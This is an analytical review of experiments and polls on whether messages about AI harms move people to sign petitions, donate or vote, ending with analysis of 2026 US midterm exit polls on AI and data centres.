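Their groups were a reasonable size for measuring stated willingness. The registered plan was for 2,900 people in each, enough to detect a change from 45% to about 49%. But the number of signatures was also a primary outcome, and the researchers left blank the field for the smallest effect the experiment could detect. If they had divided the same 11,418 people into two groups instead of four, each would have had about 5,700, just enough to detect a rise from 3% to 4%, but they could have tested only one speech instead of three.

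Researchers can also make the action easier, for example by giving people a direct link to the petition. If 25% of the control group then signs, a message that increases signing by a third raises it to about 33%. Detecting that takes about 460 people in each group, compared with 5,300 for the same proportional increase from 3%. But the easier the task, the less a campaign can learn from it about people who have to find a petition themselves or write a letter.

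### Two months later

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. The speeches no longer had a detectable effect on support for intervention or for any particular policy. The researchers note that the effects of short political messages often fade quickly, and that Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime.

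With about 750 people in each group, the follow-up had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 7 points, which is about the size of the pessimistic speech's original effect. It would probably have missed an effect half that size. So the effect very likely shrank, but we don't know whether it disappeared entirely.

Many participants said they had become more interested in the subject. About 40% said they had read at least one article or blog post on automation or AI, and a quarter said they had looked up a political leader's position. Half said they had become politically active on the issue or soon would. The questionnaire counted talking about AI with family or colleagues as political activity, and nobody checked the answers. The researchers don't compare these answers between the groups, so they can't tell whether the speeches caused any of these changes. The survey itself or the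 news may have made people curious.

The follow-up also asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how much automation and AI should become a policy priority. The paper reports no effect of the speeches on this rating. The rating wouldn't have measured salience even if there had been an effect. Despite the paper's title, its evidence on salience comes from politicians. Battiston and colleagues measured how often party leaders posted about AI on Facebook and how much space party programmes gave it, and found very little about AI in either.

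### Eleven arguments in Britain

Social Change Lab set out to study what it calls a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their participation in campaigns. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, the lab described a plan to show people different potential harms from AI and measure both their intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It originally planned two studies, one American and one British, with eight conditions each.

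The lab then ran a larger British trial, testing 11 arguments on 3,467 people, according to its own account in ZNetwork's *the data center fight is going global*. The arguments included environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental harms did best on willingness to act and extinction came last. On the lab's index, environmental harms reportedly scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and extinction 14.

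These scores are probably relative, since an index often sets the best result at 100 and expresses the others as a share of it. A score of 100 can't mean that everyone who read about the environment was willing to act, and 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of those who read about extinction were. If the environmental argument raised average willingness by 0.50 on a seven-point scale and the extinction argument raised it by 0.07, extinction would score 14. It would also score 14 if the increases were 0.050 and 0.007, in which case neither argument would be much use to a campaign. If the lab built its index in some other way, the gap between 100 and 14 could mean something else.

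The ranking is more useful than the scores, at least at the top and bottom. If the lab divided its participants evenly and gave each person one argument, about 315 people read each argument. That is enough to tell a very good argument from a very bad one, but the order in the middle could easily change in a second trial.

Responses could also change with the news. During the trial, there was a scandal over fake nude images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and participants' written answers reportedly became angrier about children's safety that week.

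The share of participants who signed the petition doesn't show that the arguments worked, because the petition called for AI regulation, which most British adults already favoured. Many participants might have signed without reading any argument. Comparing signing rates between people who read an argument and people who didn't, and between the 11 arguments, would give a better measure of the arguments' effect. With about 315 people in each group and a quarter of them signing, the experiment would probably detect only differences of around 10 points or more. ZNetwork's article gives no signing rates, so the ranking it describes is based on willingness rather than actual signing.

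A quarter of people signed in the British experiment and 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't mean the British arguments were about nine times as effective as the speeches. The participants, petitions and years were also different, and how easy it was to sign may matter more than any of these.

Messages about extinction have now ranked at or near the bottom in two tests. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans who compared 18 messages generally found those about existential risk the least compelling. The two tests used different methods in different countries, so the low ranking is less likely to be an accident of one survey.

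Jobs were among the best themes in the American test but middling in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme in the American test, so jobs were not compared with the argument that did best in Britain. The question participants were asked may also have mattered, because an argument about water or electricity suggests something to act against, such as a planned data centre, and a compelling message about jobs may not.

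Another result from the lab suggests that the most alarming argument may not be the one that moves people to act. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's report on a London protest, describes new research by the lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. If that result came from the same trial, in which the environment came first on willingness to act, a campaign that chose its message by perceived threat would have missed the one that made people most willing to act.

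According to the lab's proposal on Manifund, its funders included Climate Emergency Fund. ZNetwork reports that the fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups that work on data centres and AI, and the article uses the trial to argue that other funders should do the same. The environmental result suits that argument. The lab reportedly registered its plan in advance, which limits how far anyone could shape the result afterwards, but an independent repeat would still be valuable.

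### Anger and other things nobody assigned

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety, as theories of collective action predict. But the evidence for anger's link to action is weaker than the evidence that the environmental argument did better than the extinction argument, even though both come from a randomised trial.

The experiment randomly assigned which argument each person read, but not how angry the person became. Suppose two people read the same argument about data centres. One has distrusted technology companies for years, gets angry and signs. The other has no particular opinion, stays calm and doesn't sign. Anger and signing go together here, but the distrust may have caused both, so a more infuriating version of the argument might not produce any more signatures.

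To test anger properly, the lab would have to randomise something that causes it. For example, all readers could learn that a data centre will use a town's drinking water, and a random half could also learn that the company hid this from the town council. If that half were angrier and signed more often, that would be better evidence that anger leads people to sign, although the extra information might also work in another way, such as by making victory seem more likely.

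The lab reportedly also found that people were more willing to act on harms that are happening now, and on harms to others they feel responsible for. This could explain why the extinction argument did badly, but 11 arguments are too few to be sure. Environmental damage is more immediate than extinction, but it is also more familiar and more local, and organisations already fight it. A fairer test would describe the same harm in two ways, as happening now and as expected in 20 years.

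Battiston and colleagues assigned the speeches at random, so they can measure how a speech affected people who were already optimistic about AI. They can't tell whether optimism was the reason for that effect, because optimists also differ from pessimists in age, income and much else.

### Other actions

Battiston and colleagues did not measure donations or letters to legislators, and accounts of the British trial mention only a petition. Results for petitions may not apply to donations, which cost money, or to letters, which take more time than signing a petition and usually require people to explain what they want.

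Donations would be easy to study. Researchers could give each participant a £1 bonus and let them keep it or donate some of it to a group that campaigns on AI. Because people would decide within the survey, the researchers would know which message each donor had read. They would also know how much each person gave, which is more informative than a yes or no. People give away more of a bonus they have just received than of their own savings, so the average gift would overstate what they would normally donate, but a difference between two messages could still be informative.

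Letters are harder to record, because a survey doesn't capture what people write at home. Researchers could build a form into the questionnaire that sends the letter to the participant's representative and records that it was sent. They could then also check whether people wrote about the topic of the message, since someone who had seen a message about extinction might write about her electricity bill instead.

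Another trial, due to end in December 2026, may add evidence on other kinds of behaviour. *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao, 2024) is a registered plan to give 12,000 people in Latin America different AI tools and news reports and follow them for several weeks. The primary outcomes include political behaviours, attitudes and opinions. The public registration doesn't specify which behaviours, or whether the researchers will observe them or ask participants about them.

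## What experiments on other issues show

None of the message experiments on AI reports whether a message made AI a higher priority for people, or whether it led more people to sign a petition than would have signed anyway. Researchers have measured both effects on other issues. Television news coverage of a problem has raised its priority for viewers, and talking with a chatbot for a few minutes has led many more people to sign petitions. It is less clear whether the messages that change people's minds most also get the most people to act.

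### Four days of altered news

In November 1980, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, went to Yale University on six consecutive days for a study they thought was about how people judge news programmes. On four of those days they watched what looked like the previous evening's network news. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder had edited the tapes, adding old stories about one national problem and cutting other stories to make room (*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, 1982).

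Thirteen people saw four stories, 18 minutes in total, about weaknesses in American defence, and a control group of 15 saw none. Everyone rated eight national problems on the first day and again 24 hours after the last broadcast. Among people who had seen the stories, defence rose from sixth place to second, behind inflation. Its place was stable in the control group.

The researchers repeated the experiment in February 1981 with three groups of 14 or 15 people. Defence stories moved defence from sixth to fourth, and pollution stories moved pollution from fifth to second. Inflation stories had no effect, although the group shown them saw the most coverage (21 minutes). The average score for inflation was already 18.5 out of 20 at the start, so it had little room to rise.

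These experiments come closer to measuring salience than any of those on AI, because the order of people's priorities changed. The change lasted at least a day, and no participant guessed what the researchers were testing. But the score for each problem mixed salience with concern and policy support. It combined people's answers about how important the problem was, how much they cared about it, how often they talked about it, and whether the government should do more even if taxes rose. People also scored each problem separately instead of choosing between them.

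The groups were very small, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people instead of individuals, so conversation in a single session could have shifted a group's average. Iyengar and Kinder later reported a longer series of such experiments, along with evidence from national opinion surveys, in *News That Matters*. They conclude that issues that get extended coverage become more important to viewers.

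Iyengar and colleagues also found that viewers gave more weight to the problems in the news when they judged how well the president was doing. Political scientists call this "priming", and it is close to what a campaign wants when it tries to make AI count for more in people's votes. But the viewers were judging Jimmy Carter, who had already lost the election, so their votes could no longer change. In 2009 the political scientist Gabriel Lenz argued that much apparent priming instead occurs because people learn from the news where their party or candidate stands and then adopt that position.

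### What a few small outlets started

Coverage can also lead people to speak in public about an issue. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017), 48 mostly small American news outlets let researchers choose when to publish certain articles. In each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, randomly chose one for the articles to appear in, and counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

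The researchers compared weeks instead of people because anyone in the country could come across the articles, including people in any control group.

The articles led to 13,166 extra posts over the week, which King and colleagues report as about 62.7% of one day's normal volume. A normal day therefore had about 21,000 posts and a normal week about 147,000, so the week's discussion rose by about 9%. That is a lot for articles in about three small outlets. The effects were similar across parties, regions and sexes.

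Posting is a recorded action, though it takes little effort. We can't tell from a count of posts whether the people who wrote them ranked the issue above the cost of living, and the same few enthusiasts may have posted more often. The journalists also had to choose subjects that could wait a week or two, which ruled out breaking news. The study is therefore better evidence about a planned series of articles on AI than about coverage of an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

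### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most informative recent experiments on messages and petitions. They recruited 14,779 British adults and collected 17,950 sets of responses, because some people took part in both studies. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions. The treatment group had a typed conversation with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim, while the control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

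Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign the petition. They counted people as signing only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked to sign. The researchers also measured support for the petition and the organisation on seven-point scales, and gave people a chance to direct money to the organisation.

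| Effect of the conversation | Study 1, September 2025 (8,000 people) | Study 2, March 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed a donation to the petition's organisation instead of an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points, or £0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

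The effect on signing is many times larger than the effect on the clicking task, and the clicking effect depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty. Signing was free and took perhaps a minute, so the comparison suggests that people became much more willing to do something easy but only slightly more willing to do something tedious.

Several features of the design made signing likely. The models could answer each person's objections, and they kept returning to the petition. People could sign immediately, whereas Battiston and colleagues' participants got the link only at the end of a long survey. Because the control group never discussed the petition, the 19.7 points include the effect of just hearing about the cause and being asked to help.

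That may explain why it mattered so little what the models said. In Study 2 the researchers gave them eight strategies, including supplying facts about the issue, describing suffering vividly, helping people plan when and how they would sign, and having people imagine regretting it if they didn't. Signing rose by at least 16 points with every strategy. The largest rise was 23.7 points, when the models could mix all the strategies. When they helped people make a plan, it was 21.2 points. With about 1,000 people for each strategy, the difference between those two results could be chance.

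### Facts changed minds, but did not bring extra signatures

Compared with other approaches, presenting facts about the issue did much better at changing attitudes than at producing signatures. In Study 1, factual conversations raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while conversations with randomly chosen instructions raised it by 0.07. Signing rose by 12 points after the factual conversations and by 13 after the others. In Study 2, the factual strategy was among the best for raising support but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies. Chance would seldom produce a 4-point gap between groups of this size, and the researchers had registered this comparison in advance.

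Supporters signed more and non-supporters changed their minds more, which makes sense if signing requires fairly strong support. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on the seven-point scale still opposes the petition, while someone already at 7 can't move up but can still sign. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the scale's upper limit had artificially produced this pattern and concluded that it hadn't. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and supporters differ from other people in more ways than their opinion of one petition, so the result needs replication.

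### Whether attitudes predict signing

Hackenburg and colleagues draw a broader conclusion that effects on attitudes and behaviour are uncorrelated, so measuring only attitudes may mislead researchers about behaviour. They calculated how much each version of the conversation affected support and signing, then correlated the two effects. The correlations were close to zero, at 0.05 across the 15 versions in Study 1 and 0.18 across the eight in Study 2.

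But 15 and eight are very small numbers for a correlation, however many thousands of people took part. A standard method for finding the margin of error first converts the correlation r into a quantity z:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of versions. For Study 1, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1/√12 ≈ 0.29, so the 95% interval for z runs from about −0.52 to 0.62. Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55. The table gives intervals calculated the same way for the other correlations in the paper, which concern how much people said they had learned from the conversation.

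| What went together | Study | Versions | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 1 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| | 2 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Learning and effect on support | 1 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| | 2 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.97 |
| Learning and effect on signing | 1 | 15 | −0.15 | −0.62 to 0.39 |
| | 2 | 8 | −0.16 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

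The studies therefore don't show a link between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, but they don't rule out a fairly strong one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a campaign that tested its messages on attitudes would still choose better messages than one that picked at random.

Chance differences between the groups make a link even harder to see. Study 1 tested each version on only about 430 people, so the measured signing rate for each would typically be off by about 2 points. If the real differences between versions were also about 2 points, even a perfect link would produce a correlation of only about 0.7.

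The results on learning are firmer, at least in Study 1, where the two intervals don't overlap. Conversations that taught people more also changed more minds, but they don't seem to have increased signatures nearly as much. So there is decent evidence that giving people facts about an issue just before asking them to sign is a poor way to get signatures, but only weak evidence for the general claim that attitudes can't predict behaviour.

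A much larger body of research suggests otherwise. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reviewed 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions predicted behaviour especially well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the review among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, but O'Keefe recommends measuring intentions as a convenient and accurate way to test messages.

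The findings of O'Keefe and of Hackenburg and colleagues can be partly reconciled. O'Keefe's strongest claim is about intentions, while Hackenburg and colleagues correlated signing with support for the petition. A person can support a petition without meaning to sign it, so intention may well be the better predictor. Similar effects on two outcomes can also mean that both effects are small. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses, and found that on average the choice made little difference. If stories do slightly better than statistics on both attitudes and behaviour, the results agree, but a campaign learns almost nothing from them about which of its own two messages will do better.

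O'Keefe's review is still a good reason not to dismiss every test that doesn't measure behaviour. A campaign that can't count signatures should ask people whether they would sign, instead of how worried they are. It should be most cautious about the answers when its messages are of different kinds, such as when one gives facts and another asks for a commitment.

### Climate messages and several kinds of action

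Climate researchers have compared the effects of messages on more kinds of action than anyone else, using "megastudies" that test many messages on the same pool of people. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a test by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues of 11 interventions with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious on-screen task that funded real tree planting.

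None of the 11 interventions did best on every outcome. Writing a letter to a child about one's efforts to protect the planet raised policy support most, and messages that provoked negative emotions raised sharing most. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. That doesn't necessarily mean they made people care less, because people who had just written a letter may have had less patience for the dull task that tree planting required. Researchers who had measured only sharing would have recommended the negative messages for every purpose.

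Planting trees is also a private contribution, unlike writing to a politician, so some of the same researchers designed a second megastudy, about political action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. Participants could write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered, and could donate real money to environmental organisations. Most of the other outcomes, including petition signing, were commitments or self-reports.

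| Outcome | Intervention with the largest effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy: newsletter, video, conversations, marches | Collective action works and feels good | +10 points |
| Political advocacy: petition, letter, support for politicians | Collective action works and feels good | +6 points |
| Financial advocacy: donation, moving investments | Keep America's nature pure and sacred | +6 points |
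| Letter to a representative, on its own | Protecting nature is patriotic | From 41% to about 47% |
| Donation, on its own | Keep America's nature pure and sacred | +7% of the maximum gift |

The best intervention for political advocacy overall wasn't the best for letters, the only part of the advocacy score that the researchers observed directly. This could matter to a campaign that wants letters, but the top interventions often had very similar effects, and the separate analysis of letters was exploratory. The results support choosing a message based on the action a campaign wants, but they don't prove which message is best for each action.

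The success of the collective action intervention fits the theory that people join in when they think their side can win. Follow-up studies suggested that it worked mainly by making people more confident that action would achieve something. Some participants may also have gone along because they had just been told the right answer. *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to the study, reports that participants answered questions about whether sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching help to fight climate change. Those who doubted that sharing or donating helped were told they were wrong. The researchers then invited everyone to do much the same things.

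An appeal to anger worked less well than that theory might suggest. The intervention told people that more and more Americans were angry about inaction on climate change and asked them to write about it. It did not have the largest effect on any outcome in the table, and its apparent effect on financial advocacy was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is only an indirect test of the theory, because learning that other people are angry may not make someone angry.

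The control group's 41% shows how much a survey raises participation. By comparison, only about a fifth of Americans told IDEA that they had contacted Congress, or tried to, about anything in a year. In the megastudy, the researchers handled delivery, and participants were already at a screen doing tasks for the study. Participation fell later in the sequence, probably because people were tired. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later, but only 25% replied, too few to show whether any effect lasted.

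### Adverts that people can scroll past

LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026) describes a randomised trial involving the climate group Extinction Rebellion. More than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, who were not being paid to pay attention, saw adverts for local talks. Some adverts told people to act, with the phrase "don't stand by idly", and others asked politely. Each had a picture of flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people.

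In every city and with every picture, telling people to act worked better than asking them to, and it worked best with the picture of the flood. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the polite version to work better because of interviews they did beforehand. Pairing the flood picture with a direct instruction resembles the approach suggested by theories of fear, which is to combine a visible threat with an easy step to take, but the trial didn't test those theories.

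The study measured clicks, and Ganga Shreedhar, who led it, stresses that the researchers couldn't tell whether people who clicked came to the talks. LSE also gives no click rates, and an advert can get more clicks than the others even if almost everyone ignores it. Facebook's system tends to show each advert to the users it predicts will respond, so two adverts may reach different kinds of people unless researchers prevent this.

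Engagement was highest in Birmingham and lower in Cardiff, even though Cardiff has a greater risk of flooding. Shreedhar suggests that a risk motivates people only if they know about it and connect it with climate change.

Location also mattered in a different kind of experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided text. Participants then rated their belief from 0 to 100 and faced two tasks with real consequences, one of which involved committing money.

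The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but results differed between the three subjects and between the countries. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make a model more successful, so a message that looks more forceful may not work better. The findings also may not carry over to messages about AI, because the same model, used in the same way, influenced people differently depending on the subject.

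### Which lessons carry over to AI

The television news experiments probably apply to AI in that it has room to rise in importance. AI ranks well down most lists of issues, whereas inflation couldn't rise in 1981 because people already considered it so important. But the participants at Yale watched every story, while most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack. AI's failure to rise in Gallup's question that summer therefore doesn't contradict the experiments.

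The finding about prior supporters may be the most useful one for campaigns. Most people in Britain and the United States already tell pollsters that they want stricter rules on AI. If AI works like the causes in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, a campaign could collect many more signatures by asking people who already agree, without changing anyone's mind. But support for AI rules may be weaker than it looks. Someone who favours "stronger laws" in a poll may have barely thought about the subject, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted as supporters only people who rated a specific petition above 5 out of 7.

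None of the petitions was about catastrophic risk from AI. The closest were a petition against facial recognition and one to stop the risk of nuclear war. The results were fairly consistent across the petitions in Study 1, so a catastrophic subject apparently doesn't prevent people from signing. But nuclear weapons have been used, people know what these weapons do, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament is a familiar name. A petition about losing control of AI would have none of these advantages.

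These effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign, on AI or anything else. Suppose a campaign shows a million people a link to a chatbot and 1% of them talk to it for seven minutes. If the full 19.7-point effect holds, the campaign gains 1,970 extra signatures, or about 0.2% of the people who saw the link. The actual number would probably be lower, because people who choose to talk about a cause for seven minutes are often those who would have signed anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage is the main obstacle.

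The best climate messages would also need new material before they could be used for AI. The intervention about collective action described how the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, had advanced policies through a major American law. AI campaigners have fewer victories that large to describe, so the same message might be less believable. Extinction Rebellion could show a flood, which many people in Britain have seen. A picture of a data centre is just as concrete, but it brings to mind land and electricity more than an AI system that escapes human control.

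Researchers could settle much of this by adding an AI petition to Hackenburg and colleagues' design. With 1,000 people in the conversation group, 1,000 in the control group and a 30% signing rate without the conversation, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 6 percentage points, less than half the average increase for the other petitions in Study 1. Another 1,000 people could watch a short video instead of talking to the chatbot, since most campaigns use videos. Researchers could also ask everyone to name the country's most important problem, a question that neither the petition studies nor the climate megastudies report asking after their messages.

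## Whether AI changes votes

A candidate-choice experiment is the best way to measure how much AI affects votes, but there seem to be no published ones in which the hypothetical candidates differ on AI regulation. The closest experiments are about jobs. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide newer evidence, but it is easy to misread.

### Candidates who promise to protect jobs

Voters seem to find a promise to protect workers from technology less appealing than a promise to protect them from other threats. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) showed people in ten countries an excerpt from a candidate's speech promising to protect workers against offshoring (companies moving jobs abroad), against automation and AI, or against changes in what consumers buy. The excerpt used populist rhetoric, both populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric,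 or neither. Overall, people supported protection from technology the least, but workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked that promise in every style.

Each person read one speech and saw no rival candidate, so the experiment measures how attractive the promise is, but not how much it would matter compared with a candidate's party or position on abortion. All the candidates promised workers some protection, so the experiment also can't show whether promising to protect workers from AI is better than not mentioning workers at all.

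Other research on offshoring and technology has produced similar findings. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) describes a survey of 3,500 Americans, who were more likely to favour authoritarian leaders when companies moved jobs abroad than when companies automated jobs. In Magistro, Borwein and colleagues' *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed the effects of offshoring and generative AI on jobs and prices. They tended to prefer AI to offshoring, according to PoliSciData's *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*.

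Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) suggest that populist politicians talk more about offshoring than about automation because economic nationalists agree about limiting imports but disagree about limiting automation. A politician who attacks automation therefore divides his own supporters.

*Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (Heinrich and Witko, 2022) reports the experiments that come closest to testing whether a message can change how much AI matters to a person's vote. The researchers told a random subset of American participants about their own risk of losing their jobs to technology. Participants then evaluated invented candidates who prioritised different issues, with party labels in one experiment and without them in another. Learning about the risk did not explain which issue priorities people favoured in a candidate, but it made Republicans, and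 independents whose jobs were at low risk, slightly more supportive of Republican candidates.

So people learned of a personal threat from technology and still judged candidates' priorities much as before. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and it varied which issues candidates put first without varying whether they would regulate AI.

In a newer study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, rather than between candidates. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether government or technology firms would be in charge. The results can show which rules people prefer, but not how much those rules affect how they vote.

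### "More likely to support a candidate who..."

Campaigns often cite answers to a simpler kind of question, which asks whether people would be more likely to support a candidate who takes a certain position on AI. In a poll by the firm Guidant, 80% said they would.

Suppose that 45 of 100 voters always vote Democratic, 45 always vote Republican and 10 are undecided. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 say a candidate's support for AI rules would make them more likely to vote for that candidate. At least 70 of those 80 have already decided how to vote. They may be sincere, since a loyal Democrat can feel even better about her candidate, but at most 10 votes can change. If both candidates support the rules, the issue will probably not change any votes.

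The question also doesn't measure how much more likely people would be, and most people probably answer it based on whether they like the policy.

Pew Research Center asked a similar question about data centres, large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Among registered voters, 61% said they disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, 8% said they liked such leaders, and the other 31% neither liked nor disliked this in a leader.

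| Voters who support | Dislike a lot | Dislike a little | Neither | Like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democratic candidate | 58% | 17% | 20% | 5% |
| A Republican candidate | 26% | 18% | 42% | 14% |

In the second row, 44% of people who planned to vote Republican disliked leaders who support local data centres, even though the Republican president was one. Some of these voters may have had a local candidate who opposed data centres. Others probably disliked their candidate's position but planned to vote for the candidate anyway.

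Many Republicans seem to have done the same on election day. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

### What voters said in the 2026 exit polls

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In that day's exit polls, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. In CNN's early figures, voters who called them crucial backed Democrats over Republicans by 66% to 31%.

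Voters rated each issue separately, and about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. About nine in ten said the same of corruption. For the war with Iran the share was 74%, according to Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026). The 56% for AI therefore does not mean that AI decided more than half of votes, although the AI percentages led many commentators to say that it had helped decide the election.

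News organisations reported the 56% separately, but the research firm SSRS conducted exit polls for a consortium that included the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Figures from CNN, NBC and CBS therefore don't independently confirm each other.

Early exit-poll figures can also change, because they have not yet been adjusted to match the election results (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*). The 23% and 33% were the same when *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reported NBC's figures later that week. The 66–31 split may have moved a little, but a change of a few points would not affect what we can conclude from it.

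### Why 66 to 31 is weak evidence

The exit-poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for reasons other than AI. News reports made the two even harder to separate. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the 23% as voters who called data centres crucial, while Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) applies the 56% total to data centres and AI.

Opposition to data centres often seems to have reasons other than distrust of AI. In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults. Their article in The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. People in the CBS exit poll who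 thought AI would do more harm than good did tend to oppose data centres, but the exit polls don't show how many of the 23% wanted safer AI and how many wanted cheaper electricity.

Voters may also have chosen a party first and adopted its issues afterwards. Many Democratic candidates attacked data centres, while President Trump defended them. A loyal Democrat who heard those attacks all autumn could sincerely tell a pollster that data centres were crucial to her vote, even if she would have voted Democratic anyway. People are not good at working out afterwards what influenced their decisions.

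This could produce the whole result even if AI changed no votes. Suppose that 530 of 1,000 voters vote Democratic, 450 Republican and 20 for someone else, and that none of them considers AI when choosing. Suppose also that 152 of the Democratic voters (29%), 71 of the Republican voters (16%) and 7 of the others call AI crucial afterwards. Those 230 people, 23% of the electorate, would have voted Democratic over Republican by 66% to 31%.

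The only assumption needed is that Democratic voters were almost twice as likely as Republican voters to call AI crucial. That is plausible because, in Pew's survey before the election, supporters of Democratic candidates were about 1.6 times as likely to call AI very important to their vote.

Democrats also led among voters who cared about almost any other issue. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) lists immigration as the exception. Of those who called the Iran war a crucial or major factor, 62% voted Democratic. In Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), voters took the progressive side on nearly every issue tested, including AI. A party that wins in a landslide will usually lead among voters who name an issue its candidates talked about, whichever issue that is.

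Polls that made voters choose between issues put AI much lower. AI was the bottom option in post-election polling, at 1% of what drove people's votes, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet the same respondents supported action against the industry, placing AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

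In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) let 3,000 midterm voters pick their five most important issues. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy, health care, Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration, which got 30%. Even with five choices each, voters did not put AI in the top six.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the August survey. Among opponents of data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were more likely to intend to vote Democratic even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, so the link is not just a result of Democrats disliking data centres more.

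However, people of the same party and ideology can differ in other ways. A Republican who was angry with Trump about petrol prices might have become less willing both to vote Republican and to accept a data centre that Trump supported. To tell whether opposition to data centres or something else changed votes, researchers would have to question the same people several times. If those who opposed data centres in January moved towards the Democrats by November, while otherwise similar people did not, that would be much better evidence that the issue changed votes.

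Voters opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But a ballot measure covers only one issue, so a Republican voter can oppose a data centre and still vote for every Republican candidate on the same day.

### Ohio and Texas

Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate race, made data centres a central part of his campaign. His advertisements called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", according to Truthout. An internal memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres a bigger "anchor" around Husted's neck than anything else in the race.

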